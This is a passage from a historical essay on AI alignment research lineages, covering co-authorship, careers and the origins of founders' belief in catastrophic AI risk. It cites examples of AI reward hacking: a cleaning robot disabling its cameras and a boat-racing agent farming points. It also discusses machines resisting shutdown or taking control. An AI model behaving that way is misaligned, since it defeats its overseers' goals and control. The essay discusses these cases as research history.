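Some of the lineages' harshest criticism of one another appeared on the forums. In May 2018 Yudkowsky attacked Christiano's amplification proposal on LessWrong. He doubted that many copies of an AI, each doing a small piece of work, would add up to something both highly intelligent and safe. Christiano answered in the comments. In late 2021 MIRI posted long conversations on the Alignment Forum in which Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how suddenly AI would become powerful.

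These exchanges are good evidence that the researchers did not simply defer to one another. Yudkowsky had influenced many of the people who used these sites, and they contradicted him there in detail. But the disputes were mostly about which methods would work and how fast AI would improve. Participants who disagreed about both could still assume that badly designed superintelligence would be catastrophic, and that shared assumption received less scrutiny than their preferred solutions.

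Academic review provided another check on the work, and the lineages used it to different degrees. CHAI published its cooperative game paper at NIPS in 2016 and its off-switch paper at IJCAI in 2017, both major AI conferences. CHAI (2019) also lists conference papers on audio recognition and privacy, which reviewers could judge without a view on superintelligence. Orseau and Armstrong presented their work on interruptions at a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. MIRI's paper on corrigibility appeared at a workshop of the main American AI conference, but in late 2018 the institute said it would keep most of its new research private by default. Christiano published experiments with colleagues at conferences but made his broader arguments mainly on his blog.

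Many reviewers at these conferences had no connection to the lineages. They could reject a faulty proof or a weak experiment, but they were not judging whether AI might cause an existential catastrophe. A specialist journal might not bring in outsiders to judge that question either. *An Alignment Journal* describes plans for such a journal, with philanthropic funding and an editorial board from the alignment community.

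One of the most direct arguments with an outsider took place on Facebook in October 2019. LeCun said that machines would not develop a drive to preserve themselves unless people built it in. Russell replied with the example of the coffee-fetching machine. LeCun answered that a competent designer could change the machine's objective when it misbehaved. A member of the LessWrong team copied the exchange to the Alignment Forum.

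## How many people and papers did they share?

Some of the researchers who argued on the forums had also written papers together or worked for one another's organisations. A few people account for most of these ties. Christiano, for example, worked with MIRI for years before he set out a rival approach, and Jan Leike wrote a paper with MIRI's staff before he joined DeepMind. CHAI's professors and many of the companies' researchers had far fewer ties of this kind.

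### Careers up to 2021

The first eleven people in this table are well known for their links to several groups. The last four came from robotics or ordinary machine learning and worked in only one lineage.

| Researcher | Jobs and doctoral study | Advisory and associate roles | Internships and contract work | Workshops and conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley doctorate (to 2017); OpenAI (2017–21); Alignment Research Center (from 2021) | MIRI associate; Open Philanthropy adviser | OpenAI (2016) | MIRI workshops (from 2012) and colloquium (2016) |
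| Andrew Critch | MIRI (from 2015); CHAI (from about 2017) | — | — | MIRI colloquium (2016) |
| Jan Leike | Australian National University doctorate (to 2016); FHI (2016); DeepMind (2016–20); OpenAI (from 2021) | — | — | MIRI colloquium (2016) |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI (from 2019) | — | OpenAI (2019) | — |
| Rohin Shah | CHAI doctorate (2017–20); DeepMind (from 2020) | — | — | — |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | MIRI research associate | — | MIRI colloquium (2016) |
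| Jessica Taylor | MIRI (2015–17) | — | — | MIRI colloquium (2016) |
| Victoria Krakovna | Harvard doctorate (to 2016); DeepMind (from 2016) | FLI co-founder | — | Asilomar (2017) |
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain (2015–16); OpenAI (2016–20); Anthropic (from 2021) | Open Philanthropy adviser; FLI grant reviewer | — | Asilomar (2017) |
| Pieter Abbeel | UC Berkeley, including CHAI; OpenAI (2016–17) | OpenAI adviser (2015) | — | — |
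| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain (to 2017); OpenAI (2017–19); DeepMind (from 2019) | — | — | — |
| Anca Dragan | UC Berkeley, including CHAI | — | — | Asilomar (2017) |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | CHAI doctorate (to 2021) | — | — | MIRI colloquium (2016) |
| John Schulman | UC Berkeley doctorate (to 2016); OpenAI (from 2015) | — | — | — |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind (by 2017) | — | — | — |

A dash means that no prominent tie of that kind is on record, and minor ones may be missing.

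The columns represent ties of very different strength. Someone who takes a job in a lineage depends on it for a salary and hears its assumptions every day, while a conference speaker may leave after an hour. Three of the eleven connectors (Critch, Shah and Abbeel) had held jobs in two lineages by 2021. Christiano is harder to classify because he took his own approach with him to OpenAI. Leike, Amodei and Irving also changed employers, but they moved between companies, whose safety teams count here as one lineage.

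Even the table overstates how often people moved, because it deliberately includes well-known movers. A typical CHAI paper had only CHAI authors. For example, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) had six authors, all at Berkeley. It gave a much faster way to solve the center's cooperative game between a human and a robot, and removed the need to assume that the human is rational.

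### Which pairs of lineages wrote papers together?

The matrix shows which of the six possible pairs among the four lineages had at least one joint paper before 2018, based on people's affiliations when the paper appeared.

| | Christiano | CHAI | Industry safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI** | Yes: three mathematical papers, 2013–15 | Borderline: one paper, 2017 | Yes: one paper, 2016 |
| **Christiano** | | Robotics only, 2016 | Yes: two papers, 2016–17 |
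| **CHAI** | | | Robotics only, 2016 |

All six pairs of schools share a paper if any paper counts and Critch can represent MIRI. Only three pairs do if the paper must be about alignment or its mathematical foundations and Critch counts as a member of CHAI.

### Christiano's papers with MIRI

Christiano's first paper with MIRI was "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is false", which can be neither true nor false. MIRI cared about such results because it wanted to understand how a machine could reason about its own reasoning.

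Christiano got round the problem by letting the system assign probabilities to its sentences. One such sentence amounts to "my probability is below 50 per cent". If the system gave it 40 per cent and was certain of that figure, the sentence would be true and the system would have to give it 100 per cent. If the system gave it 60 per cent, the sentence would be false and the system would have to give it 0 per cent. The system can avoid the contradiction by giving the sentence exactly 50 per cent, so long as it is never certain of the exact values of its own probabilities.

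According to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), Christiano came up with the idea and MIRI's workshops developed it further. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) lists him at UC Berkeley, Yudkowsky at MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász at Google. Google did not yet own DeepMind, and Herreshoff and Bárász did not represent a safety team, so the paper links MIRI only to Christiano.

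The same four people and two others wrote a paper on cooperation between computer programs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. The players are programs that can read each other's code. Earlier researchers had designed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it would betray a program that behaved identically but was written differently. Barasz and colleagues instead analysed a program they called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem stuck, each waiting for the other, but a result called Löb's theorem settles the matter:

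1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. The logical system they use can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself.
4. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both do.

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, which it could safely exploit. Barasz and colleagues designed a second program, PrudentBot, that betrays such opponents but still cooperates with FairBot and itself.

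Christiano was still writing with MIRI in August 2015. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), which MIRI supported, is about how ideal reasoners could predict one another. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes. The paper instead uses a hypothetical oracle that can say whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even when that program consults the same oracle. A program could try to defeat the oracle by asking which output it is more likely to produce and then producing the other one. The oracle answers that question at random, with even odds, so the program produces each output half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who use such an oracle reach a Nash equilibrium, a standard solution in game theory in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

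All three papers appeared before Christiano's case for prosaic alignment, so they are evidence that one lineage partly grew out of another, not that two established rivals worked together.

### From MIRI's mathematics to DeepMind

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) built directly on reflective oracles. An agent can learn to predict other players only if it starts by giving some probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies they use. This is hard to guarantee because the best response to a set of strategies often lies outside the set. Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to them.

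Leike was at the Australian National University and his two co-authors were at MIRI. He joined DeepMind soon afterwards. Labelling authors by their later employers would make this a joint MIRI and DeepMind paper, although no DeepMind researcher worked on it.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports that the original did not formulate or prove its solution to the classic form of the problem entirely correctly, and gives a corrected solution. Authors from two institutions had collaborated on the original and a conference had accepted it, yet the correction came nine years later. Collaborators who can miss a mistake in a proof can also miss one in a forecast, which nobody can check line by line.

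The paper that joins MIRI to an industry team is Orseau and Armstrong's on safe interruption, but even this link depends on how we describe Armstrong, whose main post was at FHI. The paper lists both FHI and MIRI under his name. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) calls him a MIRI research associate, while Pickles, in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, introduces him by his Oxford fellowship. The paper can fairly be called a collaboration between DeepMind and MIRI, or between DeepMind and Oxford, but it counts as only one collaboration.

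The ideas in Armstrong's paper with Orseau had already passed between the groups. Armstrong had proposed compensating an agent for interruptions so that they would not change what it learned. *Corrigibility*, which he wrote with three members of MIRI, used similar compensation to make an agent indifferent to later changes in its goals. His paper with Orseau replaced the compensation with a temporary override of the agent's behaviour.

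### Christiano and the companies

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought Christiano together with researchers in industry. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used the example of an office cleaning robot to describe five kinds of accident:

- It knocks over a vase because going round it takes longer.
- It is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
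- It throws away something valuable because nobody has time to check every item.
- It experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, a Google research group then separate from DeepMind. Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at UC Berkeley. Christiano was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science and CHAI had not yet opened, so his Berkeley affiliation does not make this a CHAI paper. His FLI grant paid for most of his work on the paper, and he did a smaller part as a contractor, including for OpenAI.

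A year later, Christiano worked with DeepMind as well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested his proposal for learning from human feedback. Leike, Martic and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg were at DeepMind, while Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The system assumed that the probability of someone preferring clip 1 was

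P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. If it predicts 2 for one clip and 1 for the other, for example, it expects people to choose the first 73 per cent of the time. When people choose differently, the system adjusts its predictions. It also allows for a 10 per cent chance that a person answered at random.

Christiano and colleagues found that between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried. People also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in about an hour, although nobody knew how to write a reward for one. The method therefore worked on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it.

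### CHAI's separate authorship

CHAI's founding paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), had no authors from another lineage. All of them were at Berkeley, and they built on methods for inferring goals from behaviour that Russell had been developing since 1998. The paper added that the best way to do a task can be a poor way to teach it. In one of its examples, a person makes two office items, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, but a robot that took this at face value would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that understands she is teaching it will make 50 of each, worth 50.

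Abbeel is the only author who soon had a formal post elsewhere. In October 2016, he and Christiano co-wrote *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model* (Christiano, Shah and colleagues, 2016), a robotics paper that lists every author at OpenAI. The Shah cited here is Zain Shah of OpenAI, not CHAI's Rohin Shah. The method uses a simulation to decide what a robot should do next, then a learned model to choose the real movement most likely to achieve it. Working together could have given Abbeel and Christiano a chance to discuss alignment, but the paper is about making robots work outside simulations.

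*Servant of Many Masters* (2017), by Critch and Russell, is the borderline case of a paper shared by CHAI and MIRI. Critch came from MIRI, but he had begun working at CHAI by then, so Russell was writing with a colleague. The paper showed that a machine serving several people with different beliefs should give more weight over time to those whose beliefs predict events better. For example, if two people start with equal weight and one puts the chance of rain at 80 per cent while the other puts it at 20 per cent, the first should have four times the weight of the second after it rains.

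Critch also brought one of MIRI's subjects, programs that read each other's code, to CHAI. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites the FairBot paper alongside a 2022 paper on the subject by Critch, Michael Dennis and CHAI's founder, Russell. MIRI's workshops had studied the same problem nine years earlier.

### How much depends on a few people?

The author lists of eight well-known papers give another measure of the overlap. The eight are *Corrigibility* and the papers described above, except those on reflective oracles, robotics, faster solutions to CHAI's game and machines with several owners. They have 23 different authors, 15 of whom appear on only one of the papers.

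Seven of the eight papers nevertheless form a single chain, each sharing an author with at least one other. The exception is CHAI's founding paper, whose four authors wrote none of the other seven. Christiano co-wrote four papers, more than anyone else, but the chain would remain connected without him because Leike wrote with both MIRI and the companies. Removing both men would split it into a group of MIRI papers, including the one with DeepMind, and a pair of industry papers.

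This sample exaggerates how closely the lineages collaborated, since several of the eight papers are well known partly because they brought different groups together. MIRI and DeepMind both published many papers without outside authors. A fair estimate would have to cover all the lineages' publications.

### What does a shared paper show?

A shared paper is good evidence that its authors exchanged ideas for weeks or months, but weaker evidence that they agreed on the danger from AI. For example, Herreshoff and Bárász co-authored a theorem about truth, but that doesn't show that they endorsed MIRI's view.

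In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided the question of existential catastrophe. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, and that such scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical and said it had not focused much on modern machine learning. As with FLI's open letter, researchers who disagreed about existential catastrophe could all have endorsed the paper.

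The lack of a shared paper is also poor evidence that two groups were independent. *Concrete Problems* has no author from MIRI or CHAI, but it thanks MIRI's Taylor and CHAI's Hadfield-Menell for discussions. The 29 people it thanks also include Legg and Orseau of DeepMind, Karnofsky and Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, and senior Google researchers with no role in any of the four lineages. All four lineages and the largest funder were therefore in contact over this one paper.

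Citations also show links that author lists miss. Christiano and colleagues, none of whom were from CHAI, wrote that their work on human preferences could be seen as a special case of CHAI's cooperative game, one where the human can communicate only by stating preferences. CHAI clearly influenced the methods, but the paper credits it, so readers have no reason to mistake the two for separate discoveries.

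### Did people change their minds before they moved?

Researchers in a lineage may agree because working there changed their views, but if they already held those views when they joined, selection is the more likely explanation. Publication dates can help show which came first, although people often change their minds long before they publish.

Christiano's path is the best documented:

- **November 2012:** he brings his idea about truth and probability to a MIRI workshop.
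- **2014:** a forum post, *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, counts him among MIRI's "associates".
- **First half of 2015:** he asks FLI for money to study a machine that does what its operator would have done.
- **August 2015:** he publishes *Reflective Oracles* with two members of MIRI.
- **By June 2016:** he is doing some contract work for OpenAI.
- **November 2016:** he makes the general case for prosaic alignment.
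- **2017:** he joins OpenAI's staff.

So he had started on his own approach while still working with MIRI, and before any known paid work at OpenAI. This counts against the idea that the company gave him a new view of alignment. But he published the fullest argument for working with existing methods only after his contract work began, so contact with OpenAI's researchers may have made him more confident in it. The dates are evidence about his choice of methods, but they don't establish that he came to believe in the danger independently, because he was in contact with MIRI before he did any work on prosaic alignment.

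Critch's move also followed his interests. He was already combining MIRI's and CHAI's approaches while he was listed at both places. In January 2017 he published *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier treatment of machines with several owners, which cites MIRI's work on logic and CHAI's cooperative game.

Leike's research changed closer to the time he changed jobs. His 2016 paper with MIRI was about ideal agents that no computer could run exactly, and by June 2017 he was training neural networks at DeepMind. DeepMind's computers and colleagues probably made that work easier, but he may have taken the job because he already wanted to do it.

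Other people clearly cared about AI safety before a company hired them to work on it. Krakovna helped found FLI in 2014, two years before she joined DeepMind. Amodei was reviewing FLI's safety grants in 2015, the year before he moved to OpenAI. Shah decided to work on safety partway through his doctorate and then joined CHAI. In these cases the lineages mostly recruited people who were already concerned, so the recruits' agreement is little evidence of whether the organisation's arguments could persuade a sceptic. Schulman, Martic and Dragan would be more informative, because they came from ordinary machine learning or robotics, but their publications don't show when, or whether, they became concerned about catastrophe.

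### Careers after 2021

Most of the later moves were to companies and governments. Hubinger left MIRI's staff for Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, and Leike moved there from OpenAI in May 2024. Schulman also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year, but left within months for the start-up Thinking Machines. Shah and Krakovna stayed at DeepMind, and Dragan joined them in 2024 to lead its safety and alignment work. Christiano was one of the first trustees of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, then became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Irving went to its British counterpart. Abbeel joined Amazon, Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, and Armstrong left FHI in 2022 to co-found a company, Aligned AI. By 2026, people trained at MIRI and CHAI had worked beside industry researchers for years, so it is even harder than it was in 2017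 to count the opinions of company safety teams separately from those of the older schools.

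## Where did each lineage's belief in catastrophic risk come from?

Most of the lineages' founders already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic before they worked for one another's organisations or wrote papers together. Each could have reached this belief alone, heard the argument from someone else and checked it, or taken it on trust. People often misremember where they first came across an idea, so emails, blog posts and citations from the time are better evidence than memoirs.

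### What anyone could have read by 1966

The fear that machines might escape human control is much older than MIRI. Turing (1951) raised it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. He argued that thinking machines would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should eventually expect them to take control. He mentioned Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that destroyed its machines for fear they would become its masters. Turing did not think the danger was close. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes his opinion that such machines were "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly come within a thousand years if they came at all.

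Turing explained how machines might become able to take control, but not why that would be bad for people. Wiener gave a reason in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with a program that learned to play draughts and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He then imagined machines learning to direct a nuclear war. Fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

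Wiener compared this to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". An off switch might not help, because people may not know in time that they should use it. In his example, a bottle factory set to maximise production bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he realises he should have stopped it six months earlier.

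Good (1966), in an article usually dated to 1965, explained how machines might quickly overtake people. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that was better than people at every such task could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* gives the line about the last invention without its condition, so someone who knows Good only from quotations could easily mistake him for an optimist. He later became a pessimist. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), James Barrat reports a 1998 note in which Good suspected that his word "survival" should have been "extinction".

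The three men had not worked in isolation. Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war, and Wiener wrote that he had discussed his ideas with Turing in 1947. Both Turing and Wiener also referred to Butler.

The lineages' founders may not have learned about catastrophic risk from Turing, Good or Wiener, even though their warnings were easy to find. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing for MIRI, cite Turing and Good as earlier writers on the subject, but writers often find such predecessors after making up their own minds. A LessWrong contributor wrote the post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* because the paper's overlap with the site's own discussions was so striking. The overlap would not have been striking if LessWrong's readers had known the paper well.

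### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Yudkowsky came to the subject through science fiction. He wrote that *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of stories by Vernor Vinge, had changed his life at 16 (Yudkowsky, 1998). Vinge popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", after which intelligences greater than ours would shape events. In a 1993 essay, Vinge quoted Good's passage and objected that the machine it described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Good's idea could therefore have reached Yudkowsky through Vinge.

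At first Yudkowsky accepted only the hopeful half of it. In an autobiographical essay on the website Read the Sequences, he recalls noticing that his own ethics depended on his intelligence, and concluding that a superintelligence would have "supermorality". Another essay, *Raised in Technophilia*, describes an argument in 1997 or 1998 about nanotechnology, the engineering of machines from individual molecules. Other enthusiasts said it would be easy to defend against with, for example, walls of diamond. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attack had been easier than defence since 1945. He realised for the first time that intelligent life might not survive, but he decided that people should build AI as fast as possible so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

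In December 1998, Bostrom challenged Yudkowsky's confidence on a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limitations. Bostrom was a 25-year-old philosopher at the London School of Economics, and Yudkowsky was 19. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked. He argued that a superintelligence might know what was right and still have no desire to do it, so its builders should give it strong moral drives and make it value human survival.

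Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He thought any fixed set of values would contain mistakes that a superintelligence would amplify. If its definition of "human" were too rigid, for example, it might keep people alive for trillions of years and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. He wanted an AI that looked for the correct answers to moral questions, whatever they turned out to be. He estimated that controlling an AI's values had a 1 per cent chance of leading to "paradise" where the alternative was extermination.

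Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that builders could include safeguards, such as a clause letting people overrule the other laws democratically. He admitted, in cruder terms, that humanity might be finished if the builders got the values wrong. Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed climbing into the driver's seat while it was still moving slowly. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence. They were still arguing two months later, when Yudkowsky suggested that superintelligences would probably have no goals. Bostrom (1999), in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, answered that intelligent behaviour means acting for a purpose.

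The later case for AI risk combines Bostrom's argument that intelligence does not guarantee good motives with Yudkowsky's argument that people cannot safely write good motives down. In 1998 neither man fully accepted the other's argument, so neither yet held the view that MIRI later became known for.

Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him in 2000 that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his new institute and presumably wanted to live. Out of fairness to Atkins, he began to work out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* says he was working full time on AI morality by then, but he still regarded this work as a precaution.

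In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates the decisive moment to late 2002, and he explains it in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He was writing a science-fiction story about a mindless physical effect that forced certain outcomes. He compared this effect with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. A machine that did this well could push the future towards any outcome, depending on the objective its programmers had given it. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything in reach into unused tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

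*My Naturalistic Awakening* does not mention Bostrom, although Yudkowsky had heard Bostrom's main objection four years earlier. Yudkowsky warns that he is unsure of the order of events and that people who were there have corrected his memory once before. He most likely belongs with those who heard the argument and checked it. His long resistance makes his eventual agreement better evidence, since he clearly did not just take Bostrom's word for it.

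Bostrom came closer to reaching his belief alone, at least on the point that a mind can be intelligent without being moral. Philosophers had distinguished knowing what is good from wanting to do it since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century. But he learned about superintelligence from the same circle as Yudkowsky. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces his book *Superintelligence* to ideas he met two decades earlier as a transhumanist. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson all took part in a debate about the singularity on one of that circle's mailing lists, the Extropians list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

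### How far did *Superintelligence* draw on MIRI's work?

Karnofsky noticed that Bostrom's book resembled MIRI's message, which is not surprising after sixteen years of discussion between Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The two had also co-written *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence and whether machines could have moral status. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 conversation on MIRI's strategy, one participant was starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft of Bostrom's book.

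*Superintelligence* thanks Yudkowsky, Christiano, Russell and Legg, among many others, for discussions. It also thanks MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, for especially detailed comments. Its main arguments come from several people:

- Good supplied the intelligence explosion.
- Bostrom had been arguing since 1998 that intelligence and good motives can come apart.
- The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.
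- Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Bostrom devotes much of a chapter to it.

So the book did more than repackage MIRI's work, and Bostrom had been right on the most basic point before Yudkowsky was. But the two had shaped each other's arguments for so long that their agreement in 2014 was much weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would have been. Omohundro also had a connection to MIRI, having presented his ideas at its Singularity Summit in 2007.

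### Stuart Russell

Russell wrote about the subject before he had any known contact with MIRI or Bostrom. In 1995, he and Peter Norvig published the first edition of their textbook, whose last chapter has a section called "What if we do succeed?" Russell says in *Human Compatible* (2019) that this section raised good and bad possibilities but came to no firm conclusion.

He also independently found the problem on which CHAI later built its programme. In 1998 he proposed what he called inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that would explain observed behaviour. In 2000 Russell and Andrew Ng gave two reasons to study it, neither of them related to catastrophe. It might help scientists understand how animals and people behave, and help engineers who have only a rough idea of the reward they want. "Driving well", for instance, is easy to recognise but hard to write down as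 a formula.

The textbook's third edition, which came out at the end of 2009, discusses catastrophe at some length. It covers Good's intelligence explosion, Omohundro's argument and the proposal by Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, that engineers should design an AI to be friendly from the start. It also reports the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a program built to prove a famous mathematical conjecture might take over the Earth's resources to make more computers. So Russell, Norvig or both had read Yudkowsky years before Russell spoke publicly about the risk. It may have been Norvig, who had spoken at the 2007 Singularity Summit.

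In *Human Compatible*, Russell dates his conviction to 2013, when he decided this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. *Mocking AI Panic* recounts that he then co-wrote an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history as well as the biggest. The article named MIRI, FHI, FLI and a Cambridge centre as the few places doing serious research on the problem.

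In an essay for the website Edge that November, Russell complained that critics were ignoring the more substantial arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom. He restated the danger in his own terms, writing that if a machine's objective covers only some of the quantities it can change, it will often push the others to extremes. For example, a driverless taxi rewarded only for short journeys incurs no penalty for frightening pedestrians. Russell later told *Quanta* magazine that the solution he favoured came to him on the Paris Metro in 2014, on his way to a choir rehearsal, when he decided that the purpose of AI was the overall quality of human experience. CHAI's founding paper, two years later, opens with Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine.

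Russell had much of the case before he encountered the network, and he added his own mathematics. But the step from "objectives are hard to specify" to "this could end humanity" appears in his work only after his textbook had cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro. He heard that part of the argument from others, but few people were better able to check it, so Karnofsky was right to treat Russell's agreement as evidence, even though it was not entirely independent.

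### Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis

Legg has said that Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which forecast the growth of computing power, helped to persuade him that human-level AI could arrive within decades. He was working at the time for Webmind, a start-up led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), develops a mathematical definition of intelligence that he had worked out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. The intelligence of an agent π is

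Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments count for more, so one that takes 3 bits to describe has twice the weight of one that takes 4.

The definition measures how well an agent obtains rewards but does not specify what the rewards are for. An agent could therefore score very highly without caring about people. Legg wrote at the end of the thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster.

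Legg had been arguing with MIRI's circle before he finished his thesis. In a 2006 blog post he contended that nobody could prove a powerful AI would stay friendly. Yudkowsky (2008) described his own change of mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a post on Overcoming Bias, and Legg criticised the resulting plan in the comments. He thought that people who tried to make AI safe without a concrete design would miss important problems. He also expected that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race and have little effect on humanity's future. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind.

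The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch awarded Legg $10,000 for his research in 2008. The prize is evidence of contact between them, but it can't have caused his concern, which was already in print. He had heard the argument and publicly disputed parts of it, but still accepted its conclusion.

There is less evidence about where Hassabis's belief came from. He had wanted to build AI since his youth as a chess prodigy, and he met Legg at University College London. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Peter Thiel around the time of the 2010 Singularity Summit, and that this led to Thiel's investment in DeepMind. It also described a 2012 conversation in which Elon Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that a superintelligent machine could follow people there. Musk had not considered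 this, and he soon invested too.

### Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei

Christiano encountered the argument on LessWrong. In December 2010, as an undergraduate at MIT, he posted *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* there and linked it to Yudkowsky's essays. He proposed encrypting a dangerous AI's program in a way that still let a computer run it. The AI would then be unable to read or tamper with anything around it, and people would decrypt only a small, carefully chosen part of its output.

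The post assumes the danger and is about how to avoid it, so it is no evidence that Christiano discovered the danger himself. But over the following decade he disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether theory had to come first, how suddenly AI would become powerful and whether training could make it corrigible. Someone who accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion on trust would not have rejected so many of the steps behind it. Christiano clearly heard the argument, checked it and ended up with a different version.

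Amodei trained in physics and neuroscience and began working on AI in 2014, at the Chinese company Baidu. By then he had already talked with MIRI, in the October 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt. MIRI introduced him as a member of the effective altruism community. His publications on AI safety all came later, so we can't tell from them whether he was worried before he heard MIRI's case.

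Amodei did find his own evidence for one of its premises, that machines can pursue the wrong objective. In December 2016, he and Jack Clark of OpenAI described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, assuming that this would teach it to win races. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire as it went. It never finished the course, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. This was the kind of failure Wiener had described in his bottle factory example, now observed in a working system. Amodei therefore did not have to take the premise on trust from Wiener or Yudkowsky, although the boat's behaviour was little evidence that AI could cause extinction.

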